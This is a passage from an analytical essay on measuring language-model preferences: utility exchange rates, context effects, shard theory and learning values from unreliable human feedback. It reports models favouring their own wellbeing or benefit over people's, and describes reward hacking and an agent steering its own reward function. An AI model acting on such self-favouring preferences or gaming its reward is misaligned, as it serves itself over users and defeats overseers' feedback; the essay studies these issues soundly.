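where N is the quantity, and a and b are numbers estimated separately for each good. The logarithm means that each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. An exchange rate comes from finding the quantities at which two curves are equally high. If a is 1 for both of two countries, and b is 2.3 higher for one of them, a single life there has the same fitted utility as ten lives in the other.

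On this measure, GPT-4o's choices equated one Japanese life with roughly ten American lives, and one atheist's life with roughly ten Christian lives. They also placed the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues stress that the same model may deny such a preference if asked outright, and that the pattern appears only when many choices are analysed together. The logarithmic curves fitted closely, but the researchers dropped the goods for which the fit was not close.

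The logarithm makes these ratios sensitive to small shifts, though. With a equal to 1, a shift of 0.7 in the gap between the curves doubles or halves the exchange rate, but with variances of 1 it would move an evenly matched choice only from 50% to 69%. A modest change in how often a model picks one option can therefore greatly change the apparent value of a life, so the direction of such a preference is safer evidence than its size.

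The wording of the prompt is also a problem, because it presents each outcome as an observation and asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer. This is close to asking which observation would be better news. As Bradley's theory implies, good news is worth less to an agent that already expected it. Suppose an agent thinks that patients are more likely to recover in one country than in another. News of a recovery in the first country would then be worth less to it. If researchers treated the value of the news as the value of the patient, they would find an unequal exchange rate even if the agent cared equally about both patients. The fitted utilities therefore mix beliefs and desires. To separate them, researchers would have to ask about the outcomes while keeping suppositions about everything else fixed.

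### Checks on wording and format

Changes in wording had altered the questionnaire results, so Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for the same weakness. They translated the questions from English into six other languages, altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, introduced typing errors, and rephrased the request. They replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. They also placed the questions after long, unrelated software-engineering records. In each case the utilities correlated strongly with those from the original version, whereas randomly generated utilities did not. They tracked the utilities of seven outcomes at ten points in the software records and found very little drift.

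This is strong evidence that the rankings are not a by-product of the letter "A" or of English phrasing. It is weaker evidence that close comparisons are stable, because when a list runs from a free kayak to an asteroid strike, the extremes can keep the correlation high even if many neighbouring outcomes swap ranks. The software records were also irrelevant to the choices. When Trhlik and colleagues instead varied the task that the choice served, they found larger shifts, though the overall order stayed mostly stable.

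Explicitly instructing a model to play someone else changes the utilities a great deal. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those of Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. A model's ability to imitate people who disagree is hardly an objection to the view that it has one stable set of preferences, but it means the view has to be about the model's default character, not everything the model can produce.

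### A ranking of countries

Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), in *The silicon gaze*, used forced choice on a far larger scale, but on a narrower subject. Between March and May 2025 they sent GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million queries, each asking it to compare two places on one of 311 questions, such as which is safer, has better bread or has smarter people. They covered 197 countries and selected states, cities and neighbourhoods. Asking about every pair of countries in both orders took 38,612 queries per question. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose the other country both times. If the model's two answers differed, neither country's score changed.

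Repeating the same query produced the same answer 97% of the time. Trhlik and colleagues describe this as agreement when the options are swapped, but Kerche and colleagues describe it as agreement between repeats, which does not measure the effect of option order. Kerche and colleagues also report that GPT-4o-mini differed from the larger GPT-4o in about 3% of choices on a single question, about which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly.

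They also found that every model they tested, including GPT-4o, had some intransitive preferences, so they asked about every pair. They do not say how often transitivity failed. Their finding may be consistent with the rate of less than 1% in *Utility Engineering*. Cycles are most likely among options that are nearly equal, and many countries are presumably close on a vague quality such as having better bread, whereas the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* range from trivial to catastrophic. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that preferences are as coherent on every subject.

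About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in ties or refusals. These were most common for insulting questions about ugliness or stupidity, and least common for questions about topics such as safety or political stability. Kerche and colleagues strongly suspect that training on human feedback is responsible, though they had no access to its details.

The audit is good evidence that a model can give the same ranking repeatedly, but it is less clear that the rankings are preferences. Someone could judge that France has better bread than Chad without caring which country prospers. Kerche and colleagues attribute the results to the uneven supply of text about rich and poor countries and to common associations in that text, not to the model's preferences.

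### What forced choice can hide

When models must choose between two outcomes by answering "A" or "B", some pick the same letter for certain pairs whichever order the options appear in. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when the format allows no other answer, rather than a sign that its preferences are an artefact of position. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car, but it chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns a constant "A" into an even split, and utilities fitted to the averaged data predicted unseen choices markedly better across a wide range of models.

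The car example is persuasive, because a model with a mere habit of answering "A" would not stop doing so at sensible prices on both sides. The improvement in accuracy is weaker evidence, because averaging would also help if position caused errors unrelated to indifference.

An agent may also have no preference between two options because it cannot rank them, which is different from being indifferent. Someone may be unable to rank two careers, and still be unable to after one of them comes with an extra $500 a year. If she had been exactly indifferent, she would now prefer the career with the extra money. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can have such gaps in its preferences, but Thurstone's model places every outcome on one scale and treats an even split as equality. The prices they report for the car do not distinguish a gap from indifference. A test for a gap would add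 small sums to the $3,000 and check whether the even split persisted over a wide range.

Forcing a model to choose can also prevent it from answering as it normally would. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT to name the best country in the world, it gave a long answer with several criteria and no single winner. They concede that a forced choice suppresses ambiguity and nuance, and may suppress the effects of attempts to reduce bias. They argue, however, that it exposes associations that the polite answer conceals. That is reasonable for an audit of bias. But if the question is what a model will do when it is free to decline or qualify its answer, its tendency to do so is part of what needs explaining.

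A good fit also doesn't show that a single ranking best explains the choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that several underlying rankings predict a model's choices better than one does. Its data range from judgements about which joke is funnier to factual comparisons of city populations. If a model uses different rankings in different comparisons, a single scale could still predict most of its choices by averaging over them.

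Later researchers have applied the method of *Utility Engineering* to new subjects. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) uses it to study educational theory, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits 28 rankings, each for one model and one subject area. Each ranking predicts more than 85% of the choices held back for testing, which supports the basic finding that one scale summarises a model's answers well.

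*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* then tests whether the rankings affect how models work. Models received a task framed as a competition entry and were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Two versions of the prompt differed only in whether that outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Judges compared the resulting work, in both orders, over 8,400 pairs of prompts. If fitted utilities acted as motives, models should have produced better work for the outcomes they ranked higher. The paper instead reports a gap between utility and behaviour, so a ranking that reliably predicts which outcome a model will choose may not predict how hard it will work for that outcome.

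## The view that learned preferences depend on context

A preference ranking fitted to forced choices may hold only for the forced-choice task. Some researchers expect this of anything that learns from experience. They think training produces many separate tendencies rather than one set of preferences that a system carries from task to task, and that the situation determines which tendencies affect a decision.

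### Shard theory

Shard theory, the best-known theory of this kind, began as an account of people. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner propose that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", which they call shards. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, uses friendship as its example. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds. A process called credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and extends them to similar situations. This creates a friendship shard, which influences the person's decisions most in situations like those that formed it.

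*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a discussion on LessWrong, lists nine theses that the contributor LawrenceC attributes to the theory. One is that shards generally concern things in the agent's picture of the world, rather than reward or raw sensation, so the friendship shard is about the friend. Another is that active shards "bid" for plans in ways shaped by past reinforcement. The same agent may therefore favour different plans at work and at a party, because different shards are active.

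Pope extends the theory to neural networks. In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he argues that brains and language models learn in much the same way. Both learn mostly by predicting what comes next (sensations for brains, text for language models), and a smaller amount of reward then directs what they have learnt. He does not think that GPT-4's goal is to predict text accurately, although its developers trained it to do so. How far the theory applies to language models depends on how accurate this comparison is.

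Pope also says that people's values affect both how they compare plans and which plans they think of. A person wondering how to get someone's mother out of a burning building will first imagine firefighters rescuing her, not an explosion that throws her body clear. A forced choice between two outcomes tests only the comparison, because the experimenter supplies the options, so it would miss any effect of context on which options a model generates.

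### Whether shards would merge into one utility function

Shard theory describes how an agent's values start out. People who accept that description still disagree about whether the values would stay separate, because an agent with many contextual influences can waste the things it cares about.

Suppose an agent cares about dogs and diamonds. At the kennel, where its dog shard is strongest, it will give up three diamonds to look after one more dog. At the jeweller's, it will give up one dog for one diamond. After visiting both, it has two fewer diamonds and the same number of dogs to look after. If it used a rate of two diamonds per dog everywhere, it would refuse both trades and keep the two diamonds, so a common rate need not leave either shard worse off.

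This is a small case of what philosophers call a coherence argument. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) gives the general argument that, whatever an agent cares about, it does best by assigning consistent numerical values to those things and maximising their expected sum. As the title suggests, this is a pressure on agents rather than a guarantee about how they turn out. The pressure has no effect unless an agent notices the waste and can change itself.

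*Contra "Strong Coherence"* accepts that the dog and diamond shards may well come to coordinate on sensible plans that don't waste resources, but argues that it does not follow that the agent will use "one utility function in all contexts". The kennel example partly supports this reply. It gives the agent a reason to adopt a common exchange rate for goods that it trades in both places, but not to decide in advance how it would rank every possible history of the universe. Working that out for situations it never expects to meet would itself waste resources.

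AI Impacts also discusses researcher Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. A creature that only twitches maximises a function that scores those exact twitches highest. We could also describe the agent with two exchange rates as perfectly consistent if we count "a dog looked after while at the kennel" and "a dog looked after while at the jeweller's" as different goods. So the claim that shards will merge into one utility function rules out little until someone specifies what the function is allowed to depend on, just as Bradley's rule ruled out little until someone specified the partition.

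The coherence argument also does not determine which values an agent would end up with. Someone who is moved by a neighbour's misfortune but not by a stranger's could become consistent by caring more about strangers or by caring less about the neighbour. So even if a system's shards do merge, we can't predict the resulting values from that fact alone.

A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion argues that shard theory describes the decisions of current language models fairly well, and those of animals better than those of adult humans. But the commenter expects more intelligence and reflection to produce greater coherence by default. If that is right, context should matter less in more capable models.

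### Changing the task around a choice

Trhlik and colleagues tested how much context matters by varying the task a choice was for. They used four tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script. A fifth, "neutral" condition gave only the question, as in earlier research.

The researchers put one line before the question to announce the task and another after the options to tell the model to reason within that task. They used two lines because models can lose track of an instruction that appears only once in a prompt. The model then had up to 768 tokens to reason before choosing A or B. Letting the model reason is more realistic than demanding a single letter, but it gives the context more chance to affect the answer. They therefore repeated both experiments with single-letter answers and report that the same broad patterns held.

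They chose tasks over personas because tasks don't require the model to be somebody else. The vlog is a partial exception, since the model writes the script in the first person, as the user who will deliver it. Reddit also has a readership whose values, according to earlier research, differ from the general population's.

The five models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from developers in the United States, China and France. Together they made more than 1.2 million choices, about half between countries and half between outcomes like those Mazeika and colleagues used.

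### Rankings of countries

The first experiment was a smaller version of the audit by Kerche and colleagues, with 15 countries and six questions. Four questions were matters of opinion: which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. The other two were which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy. Each model compared every pair of countries 20 times in each order and each context.

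The researchers tested whether each model's choices on each question differed between pairs of contexts. They used only the choices that stayed the same when the options swapped places. Five models, six questions and ten pairs of the five contexts gave 300 comparisons, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of them. If context had no effect, about 5% would differ significantly by chance at the threshold they used.

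They used Llama-3.3-70B to check whether ordinary variation could explain this. Changing the context produced significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), while paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30 (10%). Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, produced them in 8 of 150 (5%), no more than expected by chance. The paraphrase figure is less certain because it is based on only three significant differences, but the gap between paraphrase and context is wide. This is good evidence that context has more effect than rewording, at least for this model and these questions.

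The differences were more common on matters of opinion (40%) than on democracy and life expectancy (31%). However, Claude accounts for 14 of the 31 significant differences on those two questions. Its choices differed in 14 of 20 comparisons there, against 19 of 40 on matters of opinion. Life expectancy has a correct answer that doesn't depend on whether the model is writing an essay or a vlog. Variation in a model's answers to that question can hardly show a change in what it likes, so some of the variation in the other rankings may not be a change in preference either.

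Context also changed the bias Kerche and colleagues had found towards the richer countries of the Global North. On matters of opinion, it shifted the gap between the average ranks of northern and southern countries by 1.9 places on average. Relative to their own averages, all five models favoured the South more when writing a vlog and the North more in the neutral condition. Mistral, Qwen and Claude favoured the South overall on these questions. An audit that uses only questions without added context will therefore tend to find a model near the northern end of its range.

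### Utilities of outcomes

The second experiment used 50 outcomes in six groups, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, rescued animals and nuclear war. The researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each context, using the same Thurstonian method as Mazeika and colleagues.

The order of outcomes was much the same in every context, with an average rank correlation between contexts of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Yet 60.8% of outcomes, averaged over the models, changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Each outcome had ten chances to change, one for each pair. Counted separately, 21.9% of these comparisons were significant.

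These results are compatible because a rank correlation depends mostly on large movements. For *n* outcomes it equals

1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the number of places each outcome moves. With 50 outcomes, the expression in square brackets comes to 124,950, so small movements barely affect the result. Suppose that 49 of the outcomes fall into seven groups of seven, and that every outcome in one group ranks above every outcome in the next. Now reverse the order inside every group. The best outcome in each group becomes the worst, but the correlation between the old and new rankings is still 0.96. A researcher who looked only at that number would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

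The groups in the real experiment did not reverse so neatly, but some changed much more than others. The table gives averages over the five models. Its last column is the rank correlation within each group between the two contexts that differed most.

| Group of outcomes | Average change in rank | Share of changes that were significant | Lowest correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 3.1 | 34% | 0.83 |
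| Human life | 2.9 | 24% | 0.71 |
| The model's own survival and values | 2.7 | 22% | 0.84 |
| Power for AI systems | 2.7 | 19% | 0.92 |
| Money | 2.1 | 20% | 0.86 |
| World events | 1.4 | 7% | 0.92 |

Trhlik and colleagues think that preferences shift most on questions where there is least objective basis for an answer. Part of the pattern may also be due to how close the outcomes are in utility. Half of the outcomes about human life differ only in the region where one death is averted, so their utilities are probably close together and a slight change could reorder them. Nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease are so far apart that even a large change would not reverse their order. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing subjective and factual questions whose options were equally close in utility.

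Some of the changes would matter a great deal if they carried over to real decisions. For six of the seven regions, Claude ranked preventing an AI system from modifying itself above preventing one death when writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog, and for none in the other three contexts. The Reddit task had the largest effects overall, with changes in rank 39% larger in comparisons that involved it than in the rest. The neutral condition was the next most unusual.

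### Exchange rates

The researchers also checked whether exchange rates between outcomes stayed the same across contexts. They fixed the utility of "no change" at zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. Rates from two contexts more typically differed by a factor of 1.55. The value of a human life relative to a large sum of money varied by a factor of about 1.9.

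This rate is a ratio of utilities, whereas the exchange rates of Mazeika and colleagues were ratios of quantities. It also depends heavily on the zero point. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1, so the rate between them is 2. If "no change" becomes half a point more attractive relative to both, their utilities fall to 1.5 and 0.5 and the rate rises to 3, even though the gap between them is the same. When one outcome's utility is close to zero, a tiny shift can multiply the rate many times over, which may explain why the most extreme 5% of pairs varied by a factor of 38 or more. The median is more trustworthy, but the paraphrase and temperature tests covered only the country rankings, so we don't know how much rewording alone would change these rates.

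### Which models changed most

Trhlik and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B as the least. Most of their measures are consistent with this, but one is not.

| Model | Significant country comparisons, out of 60 | Significant changes in rank among outcomes | Average change in rank | Median variation in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
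| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 12% | 2.7 | 1.69× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 17% | 1.5 | 2.15× |
| Qwen3-30B | 21 | 29% | 3.0 | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 18% | 2.9 | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 33% | 2.6 | 3.68× |

The outcomes in Llama-3.1-8B's rankings moved about as far as those in Claude's, but far fewer of the movements were significant, probably because the smaller model's answers are noisier. In the neutral condition of the country experiment, Claude kept its choice about 92% of the time when the options swapped places, compared with 79% for Llama-3.1-8B. Changes are easier to detect in a model that answers consistently, so Claude's consistency may explain part of its apparent sensitivity.

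Even so, there is no sign here that context matters less in more capable models, as it should if the LessWrong reply is right. This is compatible with the finding that larger models are more coherent, because Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's choices fit together under one way of asking. A model could become more consistent within each context while the differences between contexts stayed the same or grew. Five models from four families are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

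The results fit shard theory but do not test it. Under Pope and Turner's theory, an influence should be strongest where training reinforced it, so a test would require knowing what was reinforced in which contexts. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that most of the effect comes from an earlier stage, when models learn from text by many kinds of authors with different values. They argue that later training changes a model's style more than it changes those underlying differences.

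### A stable core or a family of stances

On one reading, these models have a stable core of preferences, and context only affects close calls. No change of task made a model rank nuclear war above a cure for Alzheimer's. Similarly, a person who would always choose a cure for a disease over a free lunch may still favour one charity on Monday and another on Friday, and we would not normally conclude that she has no settled values.

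Trhlik and colleagues prefer another reading, in which a model has a family of related stances, one for each context. Their best evidence is that the changes have a pattern. Five models from different developers moved in the same direction when writing a vlog, which would be unlikely if context only added noise to close calls. The neutral condition was also often an outlier. If bare questions revealed a core preference that each task changed slightly, the neutral condition should fall near the middle. The models' written reasoning also varied with context. It was most hedged in the neutral condition, and a winner emerged earliest in the news article, about halfway through.

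The pattern rules out pure noise, but it is consistent with a core set of preferences that each context adjusts in a regular way. The two readings are therefore closer than they sound, and how much they differ depends on the decision. A ranking from one context seems to be a fairly safe guide to another for choices between very good and very bad outcomes. It is not a safe guide to how a model values lives in different regions, or its own survival compared with a person's. Trhlik and colleagues are right that a single exchange rate should not count as a fixed property of a model. Their broader claim, that preferences are only well defined in the context where they were measured, goes further than a correlation of 0.96 supports.

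There is also less evidence about behavior outside forced choice. In an exploratory test, nine models each wrote 2,500 texts on 100 topics across the same five contexts, and the researchers scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The models' ranking on each trait changed with the context, but the median difference was only 0.3 percentage points. These scores measure how a text sounds, so they are weak evidence of what a model would choose.

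### Who is asking, and how

Trhlik and colleagues cite one earlier sign of context dependence in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on a model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic examined the model's preferences because, if it has any, satisfying them might matter morally.

In one test, the model saw pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 and had to complete the one it preferred. Anthropic turned the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, and repeated the test with different prompts. One was more casual and didn't require the model to do the task. In another, Anthropic told the model that other agents would complete whatever it left. Others asked which task seemed most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful. Apart from the "helpful" version, the correlations between ratings from different prompts were between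 0.73 and 0.89, and Anthropic calls the preferences "relatively robust to rewording". The ranking by helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.48 with the ranking by preference, but this is weak evidence of instability because what is helpful is a different question from what the model would like to do.

A second test produced a clearer shift. Anthropic asked the model to choose between a change that would benefit the model, such as one it had suggested in earlier interviews, and giving someone a small amount of help, such as saving a user a few hours. When the prompt simply asked which it preferred, the model chose its own benefit 59% of the time. It did so more often when the prompt added that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, or included a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. One passage of the card gives 83% for the welfare team prompt,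 but another gives 91% for that prompt and 83% for the note about training. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that the first passage is correct, since that model's rate rose from 47% to 80% with the welfare team prompt and to 90% with the note.

A sentence about who was asking therefore changed the model's choices by at least 24 percentage points. Yet when Anthropic asked the same question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, the model departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. Trhlik and colleagues similarly found that answers were stable under paraphrase but shifted greatly when the situation changed. Under every prompt, though, Claude Mythos Preview chose its own benefit more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did, and Opus did so more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

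The format of the answer can also affect the preferences a model expresses. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a LessWrong post that tests GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, reports that the models rated tasks differently in free-form and structured replies. Newer models also do not seem to become steadily less sensitive to framing. According to *Fable and Mythos model welfare*, a commentary on a later system card, the views Claude Mythos 5 expressed in interviews about its welfare were reasonably robust to framing, but less so than those of Claude Opus 4.8.

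A model's stated preferences can also differ from its choices. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that assessed two earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic, found that the model was largely consistent in reporting which tasks it preferred. Among harmless tasks, however, these reports only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to report a preference for creative and complex tasks, but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. Anthropic's own test found that the model did favour difficult tasks when it chose. The two findings are hard to reconcile, although the assessments used different versions of the model.

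Eleos also studied how the model handled requests for upbeat corporate prose. The model wrote the prose without protest when a user told it to, but declined many of these tasks when told that the user did not care whether they got done. The model may still have had a stable preference to write the prose if someone needed it and otherwise not to.

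## The view that values should be learned from a partly trusted source

The preferences a model learns in training can vary with the task, and nobody chose them directly. An alternative is to build an agent that is uncertain about what it should want and treats human feedback as evidence.

One argument for this design is that values are hard to write down. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, as measured by a reward function. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) mentions an agent in a boat-racing game that earned plenty of reward by circling a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. The designers could add a rule against circling, but the agent might then find another loophole. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) discusses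 the proposal that agents should instead learn values during development, much as children do, so that programmers can correct them along the way.

Uncertainty also gives an agent a reason to ask. The file agent described earlier keeps the file when its credence that the owner wants it deleted is 0.5. That choice loses 20 half the time, so a free and truthful answer would be worth 10 to the agent. At a credence of 0.9 it deletes the file, which loses 40 one time in ten, so the answer would be worth only 4. An agent that was certain would gain nothing by asking and would have no reason to listen to a correction.

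Armstrong gives his agent a set of candidate utility functions, each of which scores every outcome. In each possible world w, a candidate u has some probability of being the correct one, written P(C(u)|w). Given evidence e, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w|e, a) Σ_u u(w) P(C(u)|w)

The outer sum runs over the worlds the action might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The inner sum gives each world's value, averaged over the candidates.

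Unless the agent judges each world by the values that are probably correct in that world, it may choose not to ask what its values should be. Armstrong's example, borrowed from an Eddie Izzard sketch, is an agent that is evenly split on whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths, and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it acts without asking, it causes three deaths, which it values at 3/2 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to hear "cake" or "death" and will do what it hears, so asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2. But if it judged those later acts by its present, evenly split values, it would value asking at only 1, less than the 1.5 from acting immediately, and would not ask.

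### When the feedback is wrong

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the true reward, which reflects what the designers intend, from the observed reward, which is what reaches the agent. For each state s, meaning a situation the agent can be in,

observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

where C_s is a corruption function. In most states it may change nothing. But a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading, however little the designers value its standing there. Random noise would average out over many visits, whereas this error is the same every time.

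If any kind of corruption is possible, no agent can be sure of doing well. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. If a state's true reward is r in one world, on a scale from 0 to 1, it is 1 − r in the other, and the corruption functions differ in exactly the way that makes the observed rewards identical. The robot, for example, cannot tell whether the reward for showering is false and the reward for baking is real, or the reverse. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and over 100 steps its true rewards in the two must add up to 100. An agent that earns 90 in one world earns only 10 in the other, so no agent can guarantee more than 50, even if perfect behaviour would earn 100 in either. An agent's regret is the amount by which it falls short of an agent that knew the truth. In general, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

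Everitt and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. The first is that the designers can make some states safe, such as being back in the laboratory, so that feedback there is always correct. The second is that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt.

These assumptions are still not enough if the agent can learn a state's reward only by being in that state. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which at most two states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. With 100 risky states, an agent can lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best, but that state is the worst one in some world that fits everything it has seen. This can happen even to an agent that treats observed reward purely as evidence about true reward.

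The result concerns the worst case, so an agent with accurate expectations about errors could do much better on average. But the worst case is plausible here, because falsely high readings attract the agent to corrupt states. One partial remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call quantilising, is to pick at random from all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. In the same easy environments, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, this limits the average loss to about 0.06 per step. It works only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

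### Checking one state from another

Everitt and colleagues call it decoupled feedback when an agent learns about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, a robot can learn more about the reward of being in the shower by asking someone in the kitchen.

Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state gives corrupt feedback. An ordinary agent observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also both be 0 or both be 1, with one reading corrupt. If the agent can instead observe both states' rewards from either state, and gets 0 and 1 each time, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because at least one of the states gives correct feedback.

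When the reports disagree, the agent can take a majority vote, provided it has observed the state from more than 2q different states. If q is 2, it needs five reports. At most two of them are wrong, so at least three are right, and the right ones all agree. With only four, two correct reports could face two matching false ones, and the agent could not break the tie. The reports must come from different states because repeated readings from one state, such as the shower, would all share the same fault. A single report from a safe state would also be enough.

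Everitt and colleagues prove that if every state meets one of these conditions, the agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time, and its average regret then falls to zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets them only when there is no corruption. Stories about human life do better, because an agent could hear them in many places and they can describe almost any situation. So do careful human evaluations given to the agent in a safe laboratory.

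In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers what a person wants by watching what she does. Some researchers argued that such an agent has no motive to corrupt its own evidence, but Everitt and colleagues show that evidence that is already false can still mislead it. In their example, the agent always misperceives the person's action in one state. Either she wants to leave that state and the agent is misreading her, or she wants to stay and the agent is reading her correctly, and both hypotheses predict everything the agent sees. If it considers misreading less likely, it will stay in the wrong state for good.

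The majority vote depends on errors being tied to particular states, which is plausible for a faulty sensor but less so for human judgement. If most people misjudge a situation in the same way, asking more people only makes the agent more confident in the mistake. Everitt and colleagues concede that irrational behaviour and biased evaluations probably call for different assumptions.

### Estimating how reliable people are

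Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a statistical model infers a reward for each response from their choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the usual model assumes all annotators choose in the same way, although they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. One refinement gives each annotator a number β for how closely their choices follow the underlying rewards. In the usual logistic form,

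P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(reward of A − reward of B)])

If the rewards of two responses differ by 1, an annotator with a β of 3 picks the better response about 95% of the time, while an annotator with a β of 0.2 picks it only about 55% of the time. A learner that treated the two annotators alike would give too much weight to the second.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable annotators are when the correct answers are unknown. It models each annotator with a table of how often they give each label when a given answer is correct. It estimates these tables and the correct answers together through repeated rounds of maximum likelihood, then uses the estimated reliabilities to weight the training data.

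A learner that knows a source's error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies this idea to an automated judge that looks at a screen and decides whether an agent has completed its task. Suppose the judge passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures. If the learner counts each pass verdict as 8/7 and each fail verdict as −2/7, a success scores 1 on average and a failure scores 0, as they would with a perfect judge. A judge that was usually wrong would still be informative, because the learner could reverse its verdicts, but one that passed successes and failures equally often would be useless. The title of *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), a paper on feedback from several experts, lists the three options of trusting a source, ignoring it or reversing its verdicts.

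These corrections still require an assumption that can't be derived from the data. If we swap right and wrong answers throughout, so that an annotator who was right 80% of the time is now right 20% of the time, the statistical model fits the labels equally well. This is the same mirror-image problem that Everitt and colleagues describe. Researchers can avoid it by assuming that most annotators are right more often than not, or by checking some answers themselves. That seems reasonable when annotators are judging whether a program finished its task. It is much less clear when they disagree because they value different things, since an estimate of "reliability" may then only measure how close each person is to the majority. Some researchers instead fit separate reward models to individuals or groups, but this doesn't settle whose rewards the system should follow.

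*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an agent that discounts the reward of states on which annotators disagree. The paper simulates three annotators: one whose scores stay close to the truth, one who consistently gives deceptive traps a moderately attractive score, and one whose scores for the traps vary wildly. The discount makes the agent more cautious without requiring it to decide which annotator is right. But if all three gave a trap the same inflated score, the agent would not discount it.

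### Right values and mistaken beliefs

A person can also give misleading feedback because she is wrong about the facts. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes someone who wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly. Given two fragments of its behaviour, she prefers the one in which it goes left, because she believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure. In fact the left side is a dead end. An agent that knows this, and assumes she knows it too, may conclude that she values the left side for its own sake.

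Marklund and Van Roy avoid this mistake by scoring each fragment as

Σ r(state, action) + V(last state)

where r is the reward for each step in the fragment and V is how much reward the person expects afterwards. Her mistake about the grid then goes into V, and her wish for the treasure into r. Similarly, a chess player may favour fragments in which she captures the queen, but only because she expects to win as a result.

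They prove that if r and V together fit a person's preferences between fragments, then r also ranks complete futures as she would. The proof relies on two axioms: some reward function represents her preferences, and she judges a fragment by the futures she expects to follow it. They also assume that she thinks each fragment has only a temporary effect, which is more plausible for a robot moving around a grid than for the deletion of a file. Under these assumptions, the theorem shows how an agent could separate a person's desires from her beliefs, as Bradley does within a single agent.

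### Asking the mother or the father

Even if its sources are perfectly honest, an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may be able to influence what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* with a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Banking is the easier career, so it brings a reward of 10 if banking is the goal, while medicine brings a reward of 1 if medicine is the goal.

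Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child that maximises the reward it ends up with will ask the mother. It learns nothing from her answer, and by choosing which parent to ask, it has chosen its own reward function.

To define the problem, let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R|h) of being correct after that history. The process is *uninfluenceable* if those probabilities come from a fixed rule that links possible worlds to reward functions:

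P(R|h) = Σ_μ P(R|μ) P(μ|h)

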